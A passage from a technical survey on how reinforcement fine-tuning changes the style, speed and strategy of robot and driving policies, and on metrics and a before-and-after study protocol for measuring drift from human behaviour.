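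Selection was strongest for T-shirt folding. The demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so the team raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive, which allows a tenfold increase. Operators also gave these robots no corrections, because they found it hard to correct a robot that worked almost as fast as they did. If RECAP makes robots move less like people, the effect should be clearest in this task, but the paper reports only success and throughput.

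After training, the team could strengthen the method's effect by exaggerating the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the positive label. They used moderate settings because strong ones could lead to overly aggressive movements.

### Aiming for superhuman speed

Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, an account on the robot maker's own website, sets a target of 99.9% success at human or superhuman speed. The company started from policies cloned from teleoperated demonstrations and trained them by reinforcement on real two-armed robots. It reports these results:

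| Task | Robot time | Success | Throughput | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings per hour | 27.2 to 19.5 s per cycle |
| Handing a water bottle to a person | About 3 days | 80% to 98% | Up 85% | Down 35% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 78% to 99% | 122 to 279 totes per hour | 22.9 to 12.8 s |

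The reward combines success with small penalties for easily detected errors, such as a failed grasp. It has no explicit term for speed because discounting already favours finishing sooner. To exceed the demonstrations' speed, the company also plays back the policy's movements faster, raising the rate from 60 to 75 to 90 frames per second. At first, each increase makes the robot perform worse. The arm starts to retract before the gripper has closed, and in one run the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. Practice at the new speed then restores the reward, and the company raises the speed again.

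The handover task is especially relevant to human-likeness because a person takes part. An attempt ends when that person takes the item, so discounting rewards the robot for handing it over sooner. Humanoid measured success, throughput, grasping and duration, but did not report how the handover felt to the person. The robot may have saved the time inside the tote, where it needs fewer grasp attempts, or by moving its hand towards the person faster. The person would probably welcome fewer grasp attempts but might flinch if the hand approached faster.

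The same page describes a clear case of drift in motion. The policy plans two seconds ahead but carries out only the first 200 milliseconds before replanning. It receives the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out during replanning, and it learned during cloning to copy this part into the start of the new plan so that the two join smoothly. Reinforcement rewarded only the movements after the copied part, so the policy began to neglect the copying, which raised the reward in the short run. Errors then passed from each plan to the next. Joints that the task didn't need, such as those of the idle arm or the torso, slowly drifted out of place, and eventually the robot began to oscillate.

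Adding a training term that rewards accurate copying stopped the drift. The term keeps successive plans consistent but is not based on how a person moves. It would still help bystanders, because an arm that wanders for no reason is hard to predict.

Other behaviour survived or became gentler. The cloned policy could follow an instruction to use a particular arm, and it still did so after reinforcement training that included no such instructions, even when the tote stood beside the other arm. The robot stops and pulls back when the force at its wrist exceeds a safe limit, which ends the attempt and forfeits the reward. These stops became rarer during training.

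Humanoid also runs a frozen policy, such as the one training started from, on about 10% of attempts. In one run, the trained policy's reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy improved just as much. The gain came from something in the surroundings that had made the task easier, not from learning. The company uses these attempts only to track reward, but recordings of both policies under the same conditions would also show any changes in motion and strategy.

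### Practising only the steps that fail

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, where the robot practises only the steps that keep failing. Their method, PARTS, keeps the VLA frozen. People watch it fail and pick out the difficult steps, such as pushing an earbud into its case. For each step, they specify where it begins, what counts as success and which parts of the robot's action may change. A small network learns a bounded correction for that step, with a reward for completing it. AI coding agents write the programs that switch the correction on and off and judge the outcome. Nobody corrects the robot's movements during practice.

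In one task, a robot sorted LEGO bricks by colour. The bricks were smaller than those in the demonstrations, and the gripper often closed too little to hold them. The correction could change only how far the gripper opened or closed. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks sorted within the time limit rose from 54% to 82%. The frozen policy still chose every movement of the arm, so reinforcement could do very little to change the robot's style.

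In another task, the robot had to unplug a cable and insert it into a second router. It succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts before practice and 19 of 20 after 29 minutes of practice. The average time of successful attempts fell from 35.8 to 20.1 seconds, but these averages exclude failures, which were more common before practice. On the hardest task, inserting two earbuds and closing the case, the success rate quadrupled. The main result reported for the two-armed robot, an increase from 32% to 61%, appears to average the earbud success rate with the LEGO score. If so, earbud success rose from 10% to 40%.

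Su and colleagues also tested EXPO-FT, Dong and colleagues' method, which updates the VLA itself. When rewarded only for completing the whole task, it finished the cable task in 4 of 20 attempts, fewer than the original policy, and sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which the original policy did reliably. The comparison left out the human interventions that EXPO-FT normally uses, so it isn't a fair test of that method. But it does show that training for a final result can damage a step that already worked, and a change in style would be harder to notice than a failed step.

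### Ninety-six robots that copy their own successes

Researchers from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and Infinigence AI used no human actions in the later stage of training. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues taught two-armed robots five tasks, including folding a shirt and packing a phone into its box. People first gave demonstrations and then corrections, which raised average success from 36% to 81%. After that, the robots practised alone, and operators only reset the scenes, monitored safety and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

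The successful attempts go into a shared store, and the shared policy learns to imitate them but never the failed ones. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended and searches the successful attempts for the moments with the most similar camera images and joint positions. It usually picks the ten closest matches, and the policy then trains more often on the actions around them. If a robot drops the lid of the phone box, the policy gets extra training on attempts in which the lid went on properly.

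This raised average success to 97% on two robots that had not taken part in training. In the largest run, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts over one working day, or about 660 robot-hours, and success at packing the phone rose from 79% to 98%. Six people who did the same task by teleoperation averaged 75%, with individual scores from 25% to 95%. The robots became more reliable than the average operator, but nobody compared them with a person packing the box by hand.

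The shared store contains none of the earlier demonstrations or corrections, and it discards old attempts as new ones arrive. Any human style in the policy can therefore survive only if the robots keep reproducing it in their own successes. In the researchers' tests, this kind of copying sometimes made the robots less successful. With 16 robots and no search for relevant moments, success at packing the phone fell from 79% to 64%. With the search but only four robots, it fell to 51%. Copying could presumably also erode human style, since it can erode a skill even when operators check every attempt for success and nobody checks for style.

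However, a strict definition of success preserves the robot's strategy. Packing the phone has ten prescribed steps, and skipping one or changing the order counts as a failure. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 118 of the 120 final test attempts met this standard, so the robots can't have found a shortcut like pushing a can instead of lifting it. The rules put far fewer limits on how the arms move between steps.

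The method also does little to favor faster work, because an hour of successful practice supplies about as many examples whether the robot works quickly or slowly. Long pauses may be an exception. In most of the tests, a robot failed if it made no progress for more than 8 seconds. If operators judged practice attempts the same way, the training data would no longer include such pauses.

### Corrections and selection

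Human corrections can make a policy's behavior more human-like again in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where an anchor policy can only extrapolate. When an operator takes over in one of these situations, they show what a person would do, and training the robot to imitate them makes it more likely to do the same next time.

Operators usually step in to prevent a failure, so they have no reason to take over when a robot succeeds in a strange way. The value network may even label the strange actions as positive. Corrections also carry the flaws of teleoperation. *Learning from Fleet Experience* discarded the start of each takeover because operators often hesitated or made abrupt adjustments.

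One person's corrections may not represent people in general either. When the same researchers collected corrections on a single robot, success at assembling a stool fell from 63% to 2%. They suspect the policy overfitted to that robot's surroundings and to one operator's behaviour. With corrections from four or eight robots, success rose to 80%.

The effect of a supervisor's takeover also depends on how developers use it. Humanoid plans to treat takeovers at customer sites as signs of failure that the policy should learn to avoid. That would make the robot less likely to repeat what it was doing, but a penalty alone wouldn't show it what the supervisor did instead. RECAP trains the robot to imitate the supervisor's actions, which does more to preserve human behaviour.

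Selecting for success makes a policy less human-like whenever an unusual strategy works better than the human one. In the slippery-block example, pushing took over within a few rounds because grasps failed so often. The effect fades as success rates approach 100%. Suppose the human strategy works 95% of the time, and an unusual one works 98% of the time but starts at only 5% of attempts. If the policy copies only its successes, the odds of it using the unusual strategy grow by a factor of just 1.03 per round, so after 20 rounds that strategy would still make up only about 9% of attempts.

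Selection for speed can continue after selection for success has faded, because a robot that always succeeds can still succeed sooner. Amin and colleagues found that the second round of RECAP mainly increased throughput in T-shirt folding. Any drift that continues after a robot has become reliable is therefore more likely to come from rewards for speed.

None of these developers compared the style of policies trained with and without corrections. Operators' corrections may have contributed to the improvement in the collar-folding experiment, although Amin and colleagues attribute it to the robots' own practice. An appendix to the 2025 version of their paper lists 658 episodes with corrections for that experiment and about 1,000 without.

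### What the developers measured

| | Success | Speed | Motion quality | Choice of strategy | Observers' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| KinetIQ Ascend | Yes | Yes | Partly: wandering of the idle arm and excessive force | No | No |
| PARTS | Yes | On one task | No | No | No |
| Learning with up to 96 robots | Yes | No | No | Partly: required steps and their order | No |

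The two partial measurements of motion and strategy had practical purposes. Humanoid tracked the idle arm because the arm's drifting eventually made training unstable, and the fleet researchers checked the order of steps because it was part of the task. An odd movement that neither caused a failure nor slowed the robot down would not show up in any of these results.

Driverless cars on public roads pose a similar problem. If a company's cars begin to pull out more assertively after a software update, reinforcement may be the cause, but the same update may have changed the maps, the hand-written rules or the human driving data. Passengers and other drivers can't tell which change was responsible unless the developer publishes a comparison in which only the reinforcement stage differs. Peng and colleagues' work at Waymo doesn't provide this comparison, because they fine-tuned simulated traffic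 and did not test the software that drives the company's cars.

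## How drift from human behaviour could be measured

Most methods for measuring more than success and speed come from research on driving, animation and video games. Each detects some changes and misses others, so a developer has to decide whether motion, strategy or convention matters most, and whether to compare the fine-tuned policy with the imitation-trained policy it started from or with people.

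### Action probabilities

The KL divergence from the anchor policy is the cheapest measure, since it needs only the two policies and some recorded episodes. Luo and colleagues calculated it for diffusion policies by adding up the divergence at each denoising step:

KL = Σ ‖μ(k) − μ₀(k)‖² / (2σ²)

Here k counts the denoising steps, μ and μ₀ are the average outputs of the new and old policies for the same partly denoised action, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise that both policies add at each step.

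Their results show that this number is a poor guide to what has changed. Eight policies trained on Robometer's scores ended an average of 2.46 nats per decision from the starting policy, and eight trained on the simulator's own measurement ended an average of 2.33 nats away. The ranges of the two groups largely overlapped, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 percentage points in the first group and 1.9 in the second.

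A test on human recordings kept out of training has a more direct connection to people. It measures how probable the policy considers the action that the person actually took, averaged over N recorded moments:

score = −(1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

A policy that gives every human action a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gives each a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower scores are better. Some policies can generate actions but can't easily calculate an action's probability, so a developer can instead count how often the policy's choice is close to the person's.

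This test puts the policy back in the person's situation at every step, so it can't detect errors that build up from one step to the next. Cornelisse and colleagues divided each part of a car's movement into narrow bins. Their anchor policy, cloned from 30 minutes of driving, came within five bins of the human choice 87% of the time but completed only 37% of its drives cleanly. The test also doesn't separate differences in route from differences in pace. A robot that follows a person's path at twice the speed chooses a different next position at nearly every step, so its score worsens much as if it had taken another route.

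### Smoothness

Studies measure average jerk at different points on a robot. Li and colleagues used only the gripper, while Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025), in *DreamControl*, used 41 points on a humanoid robot's body. Because jerk rises with the cube of speed, a before-and-after comparison should correct for duration D and path length L:

dimensionless jerk = average jerk × D³ / L

If a robot covers the same path in 20% less time, its jerk nearly doubles, but the cube of the duration, D³, falls by almost half, so their product stays the same. Any increase in the product comes from a change in the shape of the movement.

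Spectral arc length, a score based on frequency, avoids the third derivative, which amplifies sensor noise. A Fourier transform separates the hand's speed over time into slow and fast oscillations. The score is the length of the resulting curve, with a minus sign:

score = −∫ √[(1/ω_c)² + (dV/dω)²] dω, from 0 to the cutoff ω_c

V(ω) is the strength of the oscillation in speed at frequency ω, divided by the strength at zero frequency. Plotted against frequency, it gives a short, simple curve for a smooth reach and a longer, bumpier one for a reach that stops and starts, which makes the score more negative. If the cutoff scales with the movement's own frequencies, speeding up the same movement doesn't change the score. But the score uses only speed, so a hand that takes a curved detour at a steady pace can still score well.

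Minimising jerk does not ensure human-like motion, although Li and colleagues write that it does. A conveyor belt has almost no jerk, and people's movements are somewhat rough, so a robot can become less human-like by moving more smoothly than people do. Smoothness scores also don't measure strategy. A robot that has switched from lifting a can to pushing it could still get a perfect score if it pushes smoothly.

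### How the Waymo realism score works

Other measures compare whole ranges of behaviour. The best developed is the realism score behind many of the driving results, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, introduced for simulated traffic. The calculation has six steps:

1. The simulator receives a map and about a second of recorded traffic. It then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, updating every road user ten times a second.
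2. For each road user, the evaluator calculates nine quantities. Four describe movement (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), three describe other road users (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe the road (distance to its edge and leaving it).
3. The evaluator sorts the simulated values of each quantity into a histogram. For one car's speed, this covers 32 × 80 = 2,560 values.
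4. It looks up the real driver's value at each moment and finds the share p of simulated values in the same bin. *SceneDiffuser* (2024) writes the result for that moment as −log p.
5. It averages these logarithms over time and converts the average back to a number between 0 and 1.
6. It takes a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

For example, if half of a driver's speeds fall in bins that each hold 40% of the simulated values, and the other half in bins that each hold 10%, the speed component is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.

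In the 2023 version, simulated agents that moved at random scored 0.155 and the best competition entry scored 0.645. Copying the real recording 32 times scored only 0.722, because real drivers change speed and so even a perfect copy spreads its speeds over several bins. Scores in later studies exceed 0.722, presumably because the calculation has changed, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 figures.

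Because each histogram combines all eight seconds, the score largely ignores the order of events. A car that slows before a crossing can get the same speed score as one that slows just after it. The score also rewards variety. In one test, 32 different simulations scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones from the same model. A robot that always did a task in the same human way would therefore score lower, although someone working beside it might find it easy to predict.

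Driving more safely than people can lower the score too. Montali and colleagues point out that some real drivers are distracted, so a simulator that avoids every near miss leaves out part of real traffic. Yet they gave collisions and road departures double weight to promote safety. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) likewise justifies the extra weight for collisions by calling them safety-critical failures. The total score therefore depends partly on what its designers considered important.

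Robot developers could build a similar score from hand speed, gripper opening and distance to the nearest person. For each starting scene, they would need a recording of a person and many attempts by the robot. This is easy in simulation, but 32 attempts at each of 200 scenes would mean running a real robot 6,400 times.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a comparison that does not match each road user with a particular recording. It collects the behaviour of all moving road users and compares the overall distribution P with the real one, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

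JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q

Unlike KL divergence, this value can't become infinite. But combining scenes hides behaviour that occurs in the wrong place. If simulated drivers stopped at green lights as often as they ran red ones, their overall speeds could still look normal. Montali and colleagues found in their tests that comparisons across a whole dataset weren't very sensitive.

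### Comparing body movements

For body motion, researchers often use the Fréchet distance. A neural network first summarises each movement as a list of numbers. The distance then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these lists for people (h) and robots (r):

d² = ‖μ_h − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_h + Σ_r − 2(Σ_hΣ_r)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

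Groups with the same mean and spread can still behave differently. Suppose half the people who reach around a vase pass 30 cm to its left and half pass 30 cm to its right. Their mean position is at the vase, with a standard deviation of 30 cm. If a robot's paths follow a bell curve with the same mean and spread, its distance from the human group on this feature is zero, even though its most likely path runs into the vase.

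Dynamic time warping compares individual paths by stretching or compressing parts of one recording until it matches another as closely as possible, then adding up the remaining differences. This allows paths to be compared even when their pace differs, but it removes much of the information about pauses. For example, a robot that releases a cup at once could match a person who waits for the other hand to close.

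Guo and colleagues used time warping for the similarity scores in their study of macro action quantisation:

similarity = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random distance − human distance)

The human distance is how much people's recordings differ from each other. Many robot studies lack this reference. High similarity doesn't mean the robot can do the task. When hammering a nail, two of the restricted agents scored above 0.9 for action similarity but never drove the nail in.

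### Classifiers that tell agents from people

A developer can also train a classifier on recordings labelled "human" or "agent". If it can't beat 50% accuracy on new recordings, half of them human, it has found no difference. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) argues for automating the decision because human judges take a lot of time and simple rules, such as counting collisions, miss finer details.

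Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained six kinds of classifier to distinguish people from agents moving through a large video game. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning and reached their goals reliably. On new recordings, the classifiers were right 58% to 85% of the time. The two most accurate used only the character's position, not the video.

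But every classifier did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, which is the comparison a before-and-after study of fine-tuning needs. If a classifier recognises the clone 98% of the time and the fine-tuned policy 99% of the time, those rates barely indicate which is closer to people.

A classifier may also rely on details that no bystander would notice. For example, the agents in the game could turn only by fixed angles, while the human players used a mouse, and a classifier could use that difference to tell them apart. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using the classifier's output as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a classifier that doesn't change.

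### Counting strategies

Researchers can check whether a robot has switched from lifting a can to pushing it by defining both strategies and counting how often the robot uses each. Luo and colleagues did this with the simulator's record of joints and contacts. When they varied the limit for counting a drawer as wrongly opened from 5 to 50 mm, instead of the original 20 mm, the increase after training on Robometer's scores stayed between 10.3 and 12.1 points, so the choice of limit made little difference.

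The choice of categories had a larger effect. The count of wrong-object failures left out attempts in which the robot succeeded but also opened the upper drawer further. When the researchers counted every attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the increase was 15.7 points instead of 10.9. Labelling what the robot did separately from whether it succeeded avoids this problem.

A count misses any strategy that nobody thought to list. If the labels had covered only whether the can reached the pot, the can-pushing in SimpleVLA-RL would have counted as an ordinary success. An "other" category helps if someone watches the videos in it. Labellers should not know which policy they are watching, because they may look harder for odd behaviour if they know the policy has been fine-tuned.

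### Human judges

Human judges can notice changes that no one has defined in advance, but their answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In the Navigation Turing Test, 60 people each watched ten pairs of videos and picked the video in each pair that seemed more likely to show a human player. For 30 of them, each pair showed a person and an agent that received a coarse depth image of the scene, and they identified the person 84% of the time. For the other 30, the agent received only a few numbers about its position and surroundings, and they identified the person 77% of the time.

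By that measure the agent without the depth image was slightly more human-like. But most judges who saw the two agents side by side chose the one with the depth image (78% in the first group and 62% in the second). Devlin and colleagues suspect that judgements depend on what else people have seen. The small number of videos may also explain the difference. Everyone in a group watched the same ten pairs, so adding judges would improve the estimate for those clips but not for the agent in general.

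Guo and colleagues' best agent passed as human in 39% of direct pairings with a person. In a ranking test that also paired agents with each other, judges preferred it in 71% of its comparisons, almost as often as they preferred the human recordings (74%). Many of the agent's wins were over less human-like agents, so the ranking test overstates how hard it is to tell from a person.

Details unrelated to style can also reveal whether a video shows human control. Devlin and colleagues hid a computer name and cut the last one to three seconds from the human recordings, because players stood still while they stopped recording. In robot videos, an operator's shadow could reveal that a person was in control. Showing teleoperated and autonomous episodes on the same robot avoids the visible difference between a human hand and a gripper, but the human episodes then include the flaws of teleoperation.

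In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built a game agent that judges could not reliably tell from a person. They also analysed the reasons judges gave for their choices. These reasons can help a robot developer decide what to count in a larger study.

### Three measures of the same movements

Kalaria and colleagues compared Fréchet distance, jerk and human judgement on the same humanoid robot in simulation. They trained one policy on task rewards alone and another with an added reward for following movements generated by a model of human motion. Forty people watched the policies side by side and chose the more human-like one. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the policy trained on task rewards alone, and lower numbers should mean more human-like movement.

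| Task | Fréchet distance | Jerk (m/s³) | Judges who chose the human-guided policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 0.240 → 0.320 | 211 → 148 | 85% |
| Pressing a button | 1.220 → 0.375 | 236 → 162 | 83% |
| Punching a target | 0.417 → 0.084 | 230 → 200 | 93% |
| Kicking a target | 0.522 → 0.161 | 361 → 253 | 83% |
| Jumping | 1.216 → 0.208 | 236 → 149 | 95% |

In the task of picking up an object, the policy that the judges rejected scored better on Fréchet distance. Kalaria and colleagues suspect that the human recordings were a poor match. The recordings mostly show people picking things up at waist height, while the short robot often reached to shoulder height. Comparisons with human data can therefore mislead if the people did a different task from the robot or had a different build.

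On the other four tasks, the Fréchet distance matched the judges' preferences better than jerk did. Ranking the tasks by the proportional drop in distance gives the same order as ranking them by those preferences, although button and kick are nearly tied on both. Jerk fell least for punching, by 13%, yet 93% of judges preferred the human-guided punch. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the punching result is a reason not to treat smoothness as a substitute for human judgement.

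The judges may also have responded to the robot's success at the task. In 1,000 simulated tests, the policy trained with task rewards alone never completed a jump and picked up the object only 15% of the time. A robot that stretches its knees without leaving the ground looks less human than one that jumps, whatever its style. Training also penalised the human-guided policy for high accelerations and abrupt changes in action, which partly explains its lower jerk. Neither policy started from behaviour cloning, so the comparison does more to validate the measures than to show what fine-tuning does.

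### Can people forecast the robot's next move?

None of these measures tests predictability directly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) gives the standard definitions of predictable and legible motion, with a formula for each. If a robot is reaching for one of two adjacent cups, the direct path is predictable to someone who knows which cup is the goal. Swinging wide is more legible because it helps an observer who doesn't know the goal tell which cup the robot is reaching for.

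Their formula for predictability assumes that people expect efficient movement. It gives each path a score of exp(−C), where C is the path's cost, such as its length or effort. This is a problem when measuring fine-tuned robots, because training often makes them more efficient. If C covers only effort, pushing an object across the table could score as more predictable than lifting it, even if everyone watching expects a lift.

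Legibility is the probability that an observer assigns to the correct goal, averaged over the movement, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = Σ P(goal | movement up to t) × (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

T is the total duration. In a hypothetical four-second reach, observers guess the goal after one, two and three seconds. If the probabilities they assign to the correct cup are 50%, 70% and 95%, legibility is (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.95)/6 = 0.64. If fine-tuning leaves them undecided at two seconds, so that the probabilities are 50%, 50% and 95%, legibility falls to 0.58.

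Observers can also test predictability without a cost formula. They learn the goal, watch part of an episode and choose which of four pictures shows the robot one second later, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. If they are less accurate for the fine-tuned policy than for the clone, with the same starting scenes, the robot has become harder to predict. Stopping each video just before a grasp, a change of direction or a handover makes the test harder and more useful, because most of the time a robot continues its current movement.

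The observers' experience also matters. People who have never seen the robot show how a visitor would react, while people who have first watched the clone for an hour show how a colleague would just after an update. Testing the second group again after an hour with the new policy would show whether they adapt. A robot that repeats one strange movement could do badly at first and very well later.

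### How the measures react to the same change

The table shows how five measures would probably respond to four changes in a robot's behaviour. Jerk here is the ordinary average, not corrected for speed.

| Change after fine-tuning | KL per step | Average jerk | Time-warped path | Strategy count | Observers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same path at twice the speed | Rises at most steps | Eight times higher | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Worse on timing |
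| A smooth push instead of a lift | May rise only slightly | Little change | Changes clearly | Changes clearly | Worse at first |
| A tremble of 1 mm | Depends on the anchor's spread | Rises sharply | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Little change |
| No pause before letting go of a cup | Rises at a few steps | Little change | Almost unchanged | Changes only if someone labels pauses | Worse on the moment of release |

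No single measure detects all four changes clearly. Strategy counts and forecasts take more human work than the other measures, but they come closest to measuring what matters to a bystander.

### A protocol for a before-and-after study

A study that combines these measures could follow seven steps:

1. Freeze the imitation-trained policy and record how it generates actions. One of Luo and colleagues' starting policies succeeded in 23% of attempts with a fast five-step sampler and 31% with its normal 100-step one. Comparing a clone on one sampler with a fine-tuned policy on the other would have mixed this difference with the effect of training.
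2. Run both policies from the same starting scenes, none of which appeared in training.
3. Record people doing the task from those scenes, both by hand and by teleoperation. Measure how much the people differ from each other.
4. Define the strategies before looking at the results, and have people label the episodes without knowing which policy they show.
5. Analyse all episodes, then only the scenes in which both policies succeeded. A clone's successes may come mostly from easy scenes, so comparing them with all of the new policy's successes can be misleading.
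6. Report duration with every measure of motion, and use scores that correct for speed.
7. Repeat the fine-tuning at least five times. To find out whether a particular reward caused the drift, repeat it with a different reward too.

Comparing a policy with recorded human behaviour can change how its results look. Cornelisse and colleagues' anchored car left the road in 1.2–1.4% of drives, about twice as often as the car without an anchor. But when they replayed recorded human driving in the simulator, using the same set of possible movements as the policies, it also left the mapped road 1.2% of the time. By this standard, the anchored car was close to human and the other car stayed on the road more strictly than people do, although the test scenes may not have been identical.

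The number of episodes also matters. In one hardware test by Luo and colleagues, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after fine-tuning. With 40 trials per policy, the 95% interval for the change ran from about −5 to +34 points, which is too wide to show whether the underlying rate had risen. With 200 trials per policy, the same rates would give an interval of about +6 to +24 points.

The following example is invented. A robot moves a mug to a spot beside a kettle, either by lifting it or by sliding it across the table. The clone and the fine-tuned policy each make one attempt from the same 200 starting scenes:

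| | Fine-tuned policy slides | Fine-tuned policy lifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone slides | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Clone lifts | 30 | 158 | 188 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The share of slides rises from 6% to 19%, an increase of 13 points. Only the 34 scenes in which the policies chose differently affect the paired standard error:

√(34 − 26²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

where 26 is the difference between 30 and 4. The 95% interval is 13 ± 5.4, or about 8 to 18 points. This policy clearly slides the mug more often than the clone does.

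That interval applies only to this trained policy. Suppose the developer repeats the fine-tuning four more times, and the five policies slide the mug in 19%, 7%, 24%, 11% and 29% of attempts. The average increase over the clone is 12 points, but the runs differ so much that the 95% interval for the effect of the training method is about 1 to 23 points. This interval still leaves out the uncertainty in the clone's 6%, which all five comparisons share. Luo and colleagues handled both sources of uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the training runs and the test scenes together.

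Suppose that, in the scenes where both policies lift the mug, average jerk is 30% higher after fine-tuning and the movement takes 10% less time. The extra speed alone would raise jerk by 37% (a factor of 1/0.9³), so there is no sign that the movement became rougher for any other reason.

Suppose that 20 people move the mug by hand, ten times each, and slide it in 22% of attempts. The fine-tuned policies slide it in 18% on average, so they have drifted away from the clone and towards people. Yet observers who know the clone well might correctly forecast the next movement in 81% of the clone's episodes but only 66% of the fine-tuned policies' episodes. The robot would then have a more human-like strategy, but people used to working with it would find it less predictable, at least at first.
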